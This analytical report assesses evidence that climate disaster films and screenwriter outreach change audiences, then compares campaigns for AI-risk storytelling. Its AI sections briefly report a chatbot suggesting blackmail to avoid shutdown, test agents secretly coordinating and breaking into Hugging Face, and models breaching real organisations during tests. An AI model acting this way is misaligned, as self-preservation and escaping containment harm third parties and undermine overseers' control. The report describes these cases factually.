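Climate communicators have argued for years about whether frightening stories help. In Howell's summary of the case against them, fear can lead to denial, apathy or anger, and sometimes to behaviour that makes matters worse, such as buying a large, fuel-hungry car to feel safer in dangerous weather. People also need a positive vision to keep going because results come slowly. On this view, a disaster film is likely to leave its audience worried and passive.

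German viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* were more optimistic about limiting climate change after the film than before it. Asked for its main message, 82.1% chose saving the climate to avoid a disaster, and 9.6% chose the message that nothing can be done. *The Age of Stupid* is bleaker, but its viewers still became more confident that they could do something.

A minority did react as the critics of fear predict. After *The Age of Stupid*, 15% felt more confused about what they could do, and 11.3% felt less convinced that cutting their emissions had any point. Climate novels left many readers feeling helpless or guilty, as did one of the climate games. Howell points out that the Edinburgh audience already knew a lot about reducing emissions and had contact with campaign groups, which may have helped them respond constructively. A general audience would know less and have fewer such contacts.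 In Norwich, 15.3% said they would like to act on climate change but did not know enough about it.

It is also unclear how much fear these films produced. Reusswig and colleagues found no change in how afraid viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* were of climate change. The film is an adventure in which a father rescues his son and the American president apologises to the world, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of real dread.

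Much of the argument over whether frightening climate films work continues because people use "works" for several different outcomes. The evidence is strongest for concern, which rose in Norwich and was higher among American viewers than among non-viewers. But concern is easy to express, and Leiserowitz found that many Americans were concerned about global warming while far fewer actively worried about it. He thinks this explains why they gave it low priority.

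Support for policy also seems to have grown. In Germany, the share of viewers who called climate protection expensive but necessary rose from 62.2% to 71.0% after they watched a disaster film, mainly because fewer still believed that it would pay for itself. Supporting climate protection is harder when you expect it to be expensive. Viewers also assigned more of the responsibility to governments and business, and less to individuals like themselves. Campaigners for new laws could welcome this change, but those who want people to insulate their homes would not.

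There is less evidence on whether the films got people talking about climate change. The Sierra Club reports that American viewers felt more comfortable discussing it with friends and family. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart measured behaviour by collecting visitor numbers from six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher from ten days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. The rise began before the public could see the film, so at least the early part came from publicity and news coverage. Two of the websites opened only on the release date and missed the first week of extra interest. Organisations that plan to use a film to attract visitors should have their material ready before the premiere.

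The case for frightening films is weakest for actions that take effort or money. In Norwich, 43.9% of viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* promised to do more than they already did, but only 2.7% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. In the American survey, viewers were more inclined than non-viewers to plan on buying a fuel-efficient car next time, but nobody checked what they bought. According to Howell, none of the five studies of the film investigated whether viewers took any action because of it.

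None of these studies compares a frightening film with a hopeful one, so they cannot show that hope would have done better. The stronger support for hopeful stories comes from written ones such as George's lunch, in which a character does something the reader could do. That is closer to the clinic visits and HIV tests in the health dramas than to optimism about the future. A film might therefore be as frightening as its makers like, provided it also shows a credible action. *The Age of Stupid* largely left this out, and six months later its director started a separate campaign that asked people to cut their emissions by 10% in 2010.

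### What researchers have hardly studied

USC Public Exchange considers the effects of environmental media on attitudes, knowledge and intentions "well-established". That is a generous reading of the evidence, because many of the film studies had no control group. Public Exchange's database is also meant to help people make the case for more climate stories, and studies that found no effect are less useful for that.

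According to the summary, however, researchers know little about how long effects last or whether viewers change their behaviour, partly because such studies take time and money. Little public data exists on the emotions that climate stories arouse, and the summary lists the comparison of dystopian with hopeful films as a question for the future. People outside the companies that hold the figures also know little about whether climate stories attract younger viewers or new subscribers.

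The long-term studies are expensive because they need large samples to detect small effects. Suppose a streaming service recommends a climate series to a randomly chosen half of a group of subscribers, and this raises the share who watch it from 5% to 25%. If 5% of those additional viewers become concerned because of the series, the share of concerned people would differ between the two halves by only one percentage point. Each half would need about 16,000 people for that difference to reach statistical significance. Charities can't easily pay for a survey that large, but a streaming service already has the subscribers and knows what they watched.

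The table summarises the film and television studies, beginning with those that compared the same people before and after.

| Film and audience | Design | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Stupid*, 241 people in Edinburgh | Same people before, after and 10–14 weeks later | More motivation and confidence; concern already near the maximum | Gains gone at 10–14 weeks |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, 301 people in Norwich | Same people before and after | Concern up by 0.19 on a five-point scale; perceived likelihood down by 0.23 on an eight-point scale | Measured the same day; 11 people joined discussions a month later |
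| *The Day After Tomorrow*, 1,118 people in Germany | Same people before and after, with a later telephone survey of some | "Very probable" down from 41.8% to 25.7%; more people accepted the cost of climate protection | Effects shown are from the same day; 149 people interviewed again about four weeks later |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, British filmgoers | Different people before and after | More willing to fund action; less accurate about the science | – |
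| *The Day After Tomorrow*, American public | Viewers and non-viewers, with statistical controls | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Present about three weeks after release |
| *Extrapolations*, viewers of the series | Viewers' own judgement of its influence | Felt that it shaped their knowledge and attitudes | – |

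## Whether the outreach changed what reached the screen

A climate film can influence viewers even if no adviser was involved. The campaign's advisers have probably changed some scripts. But climate change was already becoming more common in popular films before their advice could have reached many of them, and nobody has shown that the campaign caused the small rise in the script counts since then.

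### A rise that began before the playbook

In the study of 250 popular films, climate change existed in 10 of the 125 films from 2013 to 2017 (8%) and 22 of the 125 from 2018 to 2022 (17.6%), according to the Climate Reality Check website. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Because films take years to make, the April 2022 playbook can have influenced very few of those 22. Good Energy had been advising writers since 2019 and NRDC since about 2020, but that was also too late for many of the films. *Marriage Story* and *Midsommar*, which TRT World's *Researchers want Hollywood to properly showcase climate crisis* lists among the films that passed, both came out in 2019. *Don't Look Up* also came out before the playbook. *Hollywood barely talks about the climate crisis* (Elam and Kravarik, 2022) reports that Good Energy consulted the film's writer and director, Adam McKay, for the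 playbook.

If the share doubled within five years mostly without outreach, it might well have kept growing without outreach, so a later rise would not by itself show that outreach worked. The claim that *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births has the same problem, because the supposed effect appeared before the series aired.

The second script count also has a timing problem. If its scripts were spread evenly over 2021 to 2024, about a third reached the screen before the playbook existed. If scripts were written a year before broadcast, only about 43% could have benefited from it. The share among those scripts would have to be about 3.7% to bring the overall share to 3.2%, assuming the other scripts stayed at 2.8%. Yearly figures would show whether the share jumped from 2023 onwards or had been rising gradually since before then.

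### Other reasons for the increase

Extreme weather gave writers more material. Truthdig notes that the 11 years to 2025 were the warmest on record. *The Lost Bus*, one of the 2026 Oscar nominees that passed the test, is about the 2018 Camp fire, which killed 85 people in California. In her published interview with Climate-Colored Goggles, Joyner attributed the 2026 improvement to climate change becoming "such a big part of our lived experience" and did not credit her own organisation. But extreme weather does not always lead to more mentions of climate change, since news coverage of the subject fell sharply in 2025 despite the fires in Los Angeles and a deadly European heatwave.

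Public concern was also growing before the playbook. The USC Norman Lear Center wrote in 2022 that a large majority of Americans were concerned about climate change and that their concern was growing. In The Independent's *Hollywood missing the drama in climate change, group says*, Joyner recalled that her first decade in climate communication felt like "screaming into the void". She said that people, including those in Hollywood, had since gone through "a kind of awakening". She said this at the playbook's launch, so the playbook cannot have caused that awakening.

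News coverage could have had a delayed effect. The phrase "climate change" appeared in 3.4% of American online news pieces at its peak in October 2021, just before the Glasgow conference, and in just under 1% by January 2026, according to Truthdig. A writer who read the news in 2021 might have had an episode on air in 2022 or 2023, which the second count covers. Scripts from 2025 onwards will help to test this explanation, because mentions should decline if writers mostly follow the news and hold up if outreach has changed their habits.

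Streaming seems to explain little of the rise in the share of films with climate change. TRT World reports that this share was higher for streaming services than for the major studios. The published totals imply that climate change existed in six of the 30 films without a cinema release (20%) and in 26 of the 220 with one (12%). Even if all 30 came out in the second half of the decade, when streaming was more common, the share among cinema films alone would have risen from 8% to about 17%. The calculation is imperfect because some Netflix films, such as *Glass Onion*, also played in cinemas.

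Growing production is an even weaker explanation, at least for television. EURweb's *Hollywood Has a 5% Problem* (2026) cites an industry study showing that the number of television episodes fell by nearly 45% between 2019 and 2025.

The campaign's effect is hardest to separate from that of writers' own interest. Dorothy Fortenberry was preoccupied with the environment throughout her first decade as a screenwriter, but it entered her work only in small ways, according to Fast Company Middle East. The magazine credits the recent change both to the mood of the times and to organised efforts inside and outside the industry. A writer like Fortenberry is more likely than her colleagues to read a climate playbook, and her next script would probably mention the climate more often than theirs even if the advice were useless. Good advice could also help such a writer most, because she already wants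 to write about the climate.

### How to tell whether advice changed a script

The most direct evidence would be two dated drafts of the same script, one from before a consultation and one from after. In the example of Ruth and Nell, the job in Phoenix might appear in both drafts and the cancelled insurance policy only in the second. If the adviser's notes also contain the insurance idea, it is fairly clear that the writer got it from the adviser. Studios are unlikely to publish drafts, but a funder could pay an independent reader to compare them in confidence.

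Writers' testimony is easier to get. Alex Maggio has said he phoned Joyner about a character for *Madam Secretary*, and an NRDC memo led a writer to pitch a new story to his showrunner. Both accounts are believable because they describe a particular request and what followed. But they come from writers who were glad of the help, and a pitch may never become an episode. The Norman Lear Center has the transcripts of *Madam Secretary*, so its researchers could easily check whether the show mentioned climate more often after Maggio's call in late 2018.

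Evidence that a production used a guide is useful when the guide asks for something visible, such as the reduction in disposable plastic in *You, Me and Tuscany*. But Universal's own sustainability programme may have caused part of that reduction. For Good Energy's playbook, website visits would measure curiosity, so it would be better to ask writers which page they used and in which scene.

None of this shows how much consulting achieves on average. Researchers would need to compare consulted series with similar ones that received no advice, which is hard because series whose writers ask for help are unusual from the start. A waiting list would solve this problem. Suppose 60 writers' rooms request a free visit, and Good Energy randomly chooses 30 to visit this season and visits the other 30 next season. Coders who don't know which rooms had a visit then look for climate change in ten episodes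 of each series. If it appears in 3% of episodes from the rooms still waiting and 10% from the rooms already visited, that would probably be enough to rule out chance, even allowing for the similarity of episodes within a series. The test would cost little compared with the consulting, and every room would still get a visit.

### Good Energy's part in the measurements

Most of the American figures come from the two script counts and the film study, all of which Good Energy commissioned or co-produced, and Good Energy uses the figures to raise money and attract clients.

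The figures may still be right. University researchers did the searching and coding, and the first count's keywords are public. The film study had been peer reviewed when TRT World covered it, although the researchers were still looking for a journal to publish it. The greater risk is in what an interested party chooses to emphasise, such as the claim that climate films are profitable, which rests on a handful of titles. Harry Winer, a sustainability director at New York University's film school who had no part in the film study, seems fair in calling it "valuable for marketing purposes, informational purposes, data accumulation".

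Independent funding would make the counts more credible, but even a perfect count of climate mentions would not show whether writers included them because of the outreach.

### The goal of half the Oscar nominees

Good Energy's goal was for half of the eligible Oscar nominees to pass the Climate Reality Check by 2027, and in 2026 it was probably still well short of that. Four films passed that year, which would meet the goal only if eight or fewer were eligible. The two previous years had 13 and ten eligible films.

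In March 2026 Joyner told Climate-Colored Goggles that she would not reach her target by the following year's deadline, but that it was "doable" by 2030. The newsletter describes her original aim as covering half of all films and television shows, which is far more ambitious than half of a dozen or so Oscar nominees. The playbook's target differs from both, requiring only that half of all scripts refer to climate change by 2030.

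For scripts, the 50% target is out of reach. The share rose by 0.4 points over about four and a half years, measured between the midpoints of the two counts. At that rate, it would take more than 500 years to reach 50%, or about 90 years if the share kept growing by 14% every four and a half years. An ambitious target may have helped Good Energy attract attention, but a funder cannot use it to judge whether a year went well.

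### Climate stories in a hostile political climate

Conditions for the campaign worsened after the period the second count covers. Global news coverage of climate change fell by 14% in 2025, according to SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). The three big American broadcast networks cut climate airtime by 35%. Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026), which draws on conversations with more than 30 climate journalists, blames competing news, staff cuts and President Trump's denial of the problem, which encouraged others to play it down. CBS News gutted a climate team that had run 61 stories that year. The journalists' audience data suggested the public was still interested.

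Politicians who favour climate action also became quieter. In *Why are so many Democrats going quiet on climate change?*, Yoder (2026) describes a belief among Democrats that raising the subject loses elections, but argues that the evidence points the other way.

Climate-Colored Goggles cites the suspension of the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel and the settlement over the news programme *60 Minutes* as signs that the Trump administration would punish entertainment companies for their content. The major studios had not ordered writers to remove climate references, which the same source counts as a victory. British and Irish companies went further and renewed their commitment to the Climate Content Pledge in November 2026, as UN climate talks were collapsing, according to C21Media's *Bafta Albert calls Climate Content Pledge ‘vital’ as COP31 talks collapse* (2026).

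If mentions would have fallen without the campaign, keeping them level would be an achievement. Screen mentions rose between the two counts while climate news shrank from its 2021 peak. But the second count ends in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and most of the films nominated in 2026 were probably in development before then. It is too early to know whether climate change will remain on screen under this pressure, or whether outreach helps to keep it there.

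### Verdicts on the campaign

Prospect calls the results of this effort "underwhelming". It mentions philanthropists who shipped artists and writers around the Arctic, and critics who found *Extrapolations* earnest but dull. The prominent climate films of 2026, which even the sceptical Heatmap News acknowledges, are a weak defence of Good Energy because its main advice is to put climate change into ordinary stories rather than make more films about it. Prospect's verdict is fair on the share of scripts that include climate change, which Good Energy chose as its own measure.

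Critics on the right object to the message as well as the results. The Blaze's *'Digger' is the canary in the climate-change coal mine* (2026) calls *Digger* a "climate lecture" and takes its box-office failure as proof that audiences have moved on. One flop is poor evidence for that, especially since the column says critics panned the film, which may have failed for reasons other than its subject. By contrast, Prospect describes a highly successful play about the Kyoto climate treaty negotiations, in which the main character is a saboteur working for fossil fuel interests.

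The charge of propaganda has some basis, because Good Energy wants to change what viewers think and recommends references so casual that viewers may not notice the intention. In its defence, the playbook is public and writers are free to ignore it. According to the Climate Reality Check website, fossil fuel companies and related industries have also invested millions in Hollywood stories. This is a reason to be equally suspicious of both sides, but it does not excuse either. Naming the consultants in the credits would answer the charge better.

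Others complain that the mentions are too slight to matter. *Marriage Story* passed the test partly because a character is described as "energy conscious", and *Justice League* because Aquaman says he doesn't mind if the oceans rise. Alison Bechdel, whose test for women in films inspired the climate version, welcomed it but worried that screenwriters might include the subject "in a kind of rote way". Climate-Colored Goggles replies that small references in romances, thrillers and comedies remind people of climate change even if they would never choose a film about it. That could be true, but the studies of climate films tested whole films, not passing mentions. Slight mentions are also the hardest to credit to an adviser, because a writer might think of them without help.

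One defence of the outreach is that it takes decades to make a subject normal on screen. The Climate Reality Check website attributes Hollywood's love of cars to decades of influence by the car industry. That comparison makes the campaign look more promising than it is, since car makers had far more money and a product that people already wanted. But the film study gives some support for waiting. If the pass rate among popular films kept rising at the pace the study found, it would reach half in the early 2040s. Anyone who asks funders to wait that long should say in advance what share of films they expect to pass after five years, and what result would persuade them to stop.

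## How AI appears on screen and who already courts its storytellers

Climate campaigners started with a subject that scripts rarely mentioned. AI has been on screen since Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* in 1927, so people who want fiction to convey the risk of an AI catastrophe first have to work out which AI stories are missing. They also compete with Google, which is paying for AI stories of a different kind.

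### How often AI appears

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, gives the broadest figures. It uses a model trained to identify AI characters in more than 24,000 film plots on Wikipedia and classify each character as a friend or an enemy of humanity. Nearly 15% of mainstream films from this decade have an AI character. That share rose in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, while the AI has been a villain about half the time for seventy years.

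The 15% is hard to compare with the 12.8% of popular films in which climate change existed. The climate researchers watched their films and left out any set on another planet, while Stat Significant used a model and counts the droids of *Star Wars* as AI. The article doesn't report how often the model agreed with a human reader. If the model caught every AI film but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be 10.5%.

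None of the studies described here used a keyword search of scripts, as the climate counts did, and that method would work less well for AI. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that they could not collect older works by searching for "AI", because many authors wrote about intelligent machines before the term existed. A search for "robot" would also pick up automatic vacuum cleaners. AI is already common on screen, so a total would be of limited use to advocates, who need to know what the machine does and why.

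### Plenty of killers, few regulators

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analyzes the plots of 113 films about AI or robots. Software sorted passages from the films' synopses into six classes by vocabulary, and the researchers then interpreted and named each class.

| Class | Share of classified text | Typical films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.1% | *The Terminator*, *RoboCop* |
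| Support | 22.1% | *Star Wars*, in which AI helps humans fight |
| Relationship | 16.8% | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14.0% | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine*, about missions to save society |
| Rule | 11.8% | *The Matrix*, *Eagle Eye*, in which a system dictates what people do |
| Institution | 8.3% | *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *WarGames* |

These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more. The classes also reflect genre as much as AI. The words that mark the antagonist class include "grab", "door", "gun" and "truck", which would fit almost any action film. The 27% therefore measures how much of the text reads like a chase or a shootout, and it does not contradict Stat Significant's finding that half of AI characters are villains.

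The institution class is the closest to the decisions that AI advocates want audiences to think about. But its typical words include "soviet", "president" and "military", and two of its main films are about Cold War defence supercomputers. Companies appear elsewhere, such as the Tyrell Corporation, which makes the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. Neither Peiro and colleagues nor Stat Significant counts the stories in which a company releases a system it knows is unsafe, or in which a regulator tries to stop it.

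The blog series *Untold AI* (Sci-fi Interfaces, 2018) compared what viewers might conclude about AI from 120 films and television shows with what groups of AI experts recommend in their manifestos. It found on-screen counterparts for 22 of the 49 recommendations. The films and shows conveyed that an AI's goals should match ours, that people should be able to switch it off, and that no one group should monopolise it. They left out liability law, methods for evaluating risk, measurements that would show when AI was becoming dangerous, and cooperation between researchers and legislators.

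Screen stories already depict misaligned AI. One lesson Sci-fi Interfaces found in them is that AI will be an "unreasonable optimizer", pursuing its goal in ways most humans would reject. But Sci-fi Interfaces also complains that AI villains are often wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", such as inborn evil or a wish for revenge. Viewers who expect a hateful machine may not recognise the danger in a system that was simply trained to score highly.

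Sci-fi Interfaces attributes some of the gaps to what works in a film. Building and testing software is slow and repetitive, and a machine far cleverer than every human leaves the hero with nothing to do, so writers give it a convenient weakness. Sci-fi Interfaces at first finds the shortage of stories about monitoring AI puzzling, since police and courtroom dramas already have formulas that would suit them. It later suggests that such stories are hard to write because the writer has to explain both the AI and its monitor without slowing the story down.

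All of this is one person's coding, from before ChatGPT, and some of it is careless. Robots appear in about 84% of the titles and AI without a body in 42%, so at least 26% must have both, but the author gives 16%. The preference for robots is still clear, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to show the software that worries AI researchers. Stat Significant found the Entity, the bodiless AI in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, a dull villain with a master plan and no charisma. Osawa and colleagues identify four types of fictional AI: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Infrastructure gives an actor nothing to play, although it may be the most realistic setting for a catastrophe. (Their 115 examples were a deliberately varied selection, so they cannot show which type is most common.)

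### What audiences take from AI stories

Most people have seen at least one film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. In another survey it cites, 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though this figure doesn't separate fiction from other content. When researchers presented people in Britain with eight common narratives about AI, most of the narratives caused more concern than excitement.

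However, people can be concerned about a story without expecting it to happen. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Decades of stories about murderous machines have evidently not made extinction the public's main worry about AI. They may even have taught people to regard it as science fiction, as some researchers suspected the sudden ice age in *The Day After Tomorrow* did with climate change. But nobody knows how people would rank the danger if they had never seen *The Terminator*, and they might worry about it even less.

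Most of the young people in UCLA's 2026 survey felt fascinated or excited by AI stories, but their feelings varied with age. Dnews reports that 44.2% of those aged 10 to 13 called the stories exciting, while fewer than 10% chose words about doom. Among those 19 and older, doom was the most common answer at 27.4%, and 17.7% were excited.

The younger children may have been thinking of *The Wild Robot*, and the older respondents of *The Terminator*. People aged 19 and over are also looking for work, and some of their gloom may come from news about jobs. Stories about hope and people overcoming difficulties were among the three things respondents most wanted to see, so writers of stories about AI have some reason to include a character who can do something about the danger.

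Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites a University of Texas opinion study as showing that entertainment strongly shapes how people see AI. A survey alone cannot establish this, because people who already fear AI may choose different films from people who already admire it.

Some scholars think there are already too many stories about AI catastrophe. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics who work on AI and its future. They felt that stories swing between AI as a cure for everything and AI as a threat, and that tales of superintelligence, while important, may distract people from what the technology can currently do. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, health and social justice. The study collected opinions and did not count stories, and the interviews took place in 2020,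 when AI could do far less. Still, advocates have reason for caution, because another film about a rogue superintelligence would add to what these experts find most overdone.

### Paying for warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made the grant that most resembles Good Energy's early funding. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant to broaden public discussion of AI and "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". Romain Vakilitabar leads the project, with PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange as collaborators. The institute published a two-sentence summary of the grant in May 2026 without the number of writers, the method or any results, so the project cannot be judged yet.

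The same institute plans to spend more on online video. Its digital media accelerator has funded 30 projects since 2025, and the application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. At that rate, the accelerator would spend as much as the storytelling grant every ten or eleven weeks.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established YouTube creators to make videos about the dangers of AI. The videos on its own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode of the science series *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The newspaper doesn't report what the creators charged, so the cost per view is unknown. These are factual videos rather than drama, but the gap supports one of Good Energy's main choices, which is to work with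 programmes that already have an audience.

View counts do not measure whether anyone was persuaded. Hank Green, the presenter who made the sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he still leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI could find out more by giving a random sample of a channel's subscribers the same survey before a video, after it, and again a month later.

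Another YouTube creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it reached 10 million views. Although the murder detail came from deep in the research paper, choosing the most frightening detail to get clicks could make the subject less credible to viewers who look up the experiment. Spartz has since moved towards narrative videos about how a superhuman AI might take over the world, which bring this outreach close to fiction.

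The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying single videos. About a dozen people, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books, spent eight weeks on the programme. At least 60% of what they made during it had to concern AI's effects on society, which included job losses as well as catastrophe. That is a firmer commitment than anything in the British broadcasters' climate pledge. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work to an audience that is about 70% women, and she said they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

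This spending has drawn criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, argues that money on both sides has polarised the debate and that the effects on civil rights need more attention. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. An OpenAI executive has blamed inflammatory warnings for a petrol bomb thrown at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Unlike Hickok, Sacks and OpenAI have obvious reasons to want fewer warnings.

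### Bringing filmmakers and researchers together

The Mozilla Foundation and the Berggruen Institute held five half-day assemblies in Los Angeles in early 2025. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences*, 91 people, most of them from the creative industries, took part in blindfolded listening exercises, model-making and discussion. They produced a report with eight rules for AI. The assemblies are evidence that people in Hollywood will give time to AI, but they were about AI's effect on creative work and did not aim to produce stories about catastrophe. Mozilla does not state the budget.

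Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI came closer to story consulting. Its *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025) describes a day-and-a-half workshop in which science fiction filmmakers and AI researchers worked in pairs to turn a research paper into a scene. The organisers ruled out scenes that portrayed AI as a threat or as a person. This kept the writers from using the two most familiar plots, but it also excluded realistic stories about loss of control. The workshop produced a set of published scenes, which is more than most workshops produce, though they are not finished films.

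Among these efforts, the 2018 series by Sci-fi Interfaces most resembles Good Energy's playbook. After each group of missing subjects, the author offers writers some premises. In one, a detective who distrusts technology investigates misbehaving AIs for a living, then finds that his best-paying client is an AI. The posts are free, but they don't include access to an expert or visits to writers' rooms.

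### Google's films

Google has its own programme to get different stories about AI on screen. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, it announced that it would commission short films over 18 months with Range Media Partners, an entertainment company, and hoped to turn some into features. Google asked for stories about the emotional and ethical dilemmas of living with intelligent machines, including thrillers. But Sean Douglas, who wrote the first film, told the Los Angeles Times that Google wanted stories that were "not doomsday tales about AI", as Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* reports.

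That first film, *Sweetwater*, stars Michael Keaton as a man who visits his childhood home and meets an AI hologram of his dead mother. It premiered in New York, according to Google's *AI on Screen premiere*, and a second film, *Lucid*, about a couple with a device for sharing dreams, was to follow. Neither plot sounds like an advertisement, though a film about grief can be honest and still suit Google because the story stays within a family. If Douglas described the brief correctly, a writer who wanted to show a technology company losing control of its system would need other funding.

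Google has not published the cost of these films or any measure of what viewers thought of them. It has since joined the XPRIZE foundation and Range in a larger film competition about the future. The competition is worth $3.5 million, according to the news aggregator AIFlow (2026). If that figure is right, it is 14 times the Future of Life Institute's storytelling grant. Google also courts filmmakers as customers. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* describes a group of creators who get mentoring and early access to Flow, its AI filmmaking tool, to make short films. Organisations that want to warn people about AI have no comparable product to offer filmmakers.

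## How AI catastrophe differs from climate change as a subject for this outreach

Google can commission the AI stories it wants. People who want to warn about AI have less money, so they would have to persuade writers, as Good Energy did. But some of Good Energy's tactics depend on features of climate change that AI catastrophe doesn't share.

### A subject writers already use

Good Energy could count almost any mention of climate change as progress because scripts so rarely contained one. AI is already a stock villain, so another mention adds little. A two-part test like the Climate Reality Check would be useless for AI, because *The Terminator* would pass a test that required only that dangerous AI exist in the story and that a character know about it.

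Story consulting may benefit because some writers already have an AI plot. Climate advisers first had to interest writers in the subject, whereas an AI adviser can look for these writers and offer them a more believable reason for the machine to do harm. Some of them will be content with a killer robot and see no need for advice.

The best defence of the killer-robot cliché is that it gives people a common reference. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up the robots in *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that". But his main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

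### Experts who disagree

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, considers it unequivocal that humans have warmed the planet, so a consultant can give a writer the basic facts without worrying that another specialist will contradict them. About one in five Americans wrongly think scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), and storytellers can correct that mistake. A doctor in *Grey's Anatomy* filled a similar gap in knowledge in three short scenes.

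Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so a character who said they agree would misinform viewers. The estimates below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares responses to a 2023 survey of AI researchers with those of the audience at a Harvard event, and from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe.

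| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5%, of which AI is about 3 points |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Human extinction by 2100 | About 17%, of which AI is about 10 points |
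| Harvard audience, before the event | Almost the same question as the researchers | Mean 50.5% |

The gap between the researchers' median and mean indicates how divided they are. If the less worried half gave 2% on average, the other half must have averaged about 30%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Field's survey found that experts fell into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

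Field also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its high estimate, although the wording of the question also differed slightly. An organisation that recruited its expert advisers from such audiences would give writers a distorted picture of expert opinion.

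Some sceptics object to the form of the argument for AI risk as well as its conclusion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI. They have a stake in the debate, since they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But the charge of unfalsifiability does apply to a familiar plot in which an AI behaves perfectly until the day it kills everyone, because no observation before that day could count against it. Other parts of the case for AI risk can be tested, such as whether AI systems deceive the people who check their work.

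A consultant can therefore vouch for behaviour that researchers have documented. They can also say that at least half of those 1,321 researchers put the probability at 5% or more, and that many experts consider loss of control possible. But nobody can honestly tell a writer how likely it is or when it would happen. A scene in which two competent researchers disagree about releasing a system would be more accurate than one in which a single person sees the danger and everyone else is a fool.

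This weakens Good Energy's offer to check a script against the science, although drama doesn't require a probable disaster. Viewers could take the nuclear war in *The Day After* seriously without thinking it likely.

### Real break-ins and an imagined catastrophe

Climate advocates often tell writers and executives that a story that includes climate change merely reflects reality. *The Lost Bus*, for example, is about a real fire. Since 2026, people who want stories about AI have been able to make a similar argument about part of their subject.

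In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

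A writer can use these events without exaggerating them. They resemble the textbook account of misalignment, since METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. But both companies were testing their systems' ability to hack, so the failure was largely in containment. Neither case came close to a catastrophe, so a writer who shows AI disabling a country is making a forecast.

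Stories about climate change require less speculation than stories about AI catastrophe, because future heatwaves and fires will be worse versions of events that already kill people. Advocates can therefore say that a thriller about AI agents escaping from a test reflects reality, but this is only partly true of a story about human extinction. They can reply that climate fiction is often set in the future too, and that nobody calls *Extrapolations* dishonest for that reason. But many German viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became less certain of climate change after seeing an extreme version of it, and a film that jumps from a break-in to extinction could have the same effect on belief in AI risk.

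### What a viewer can do

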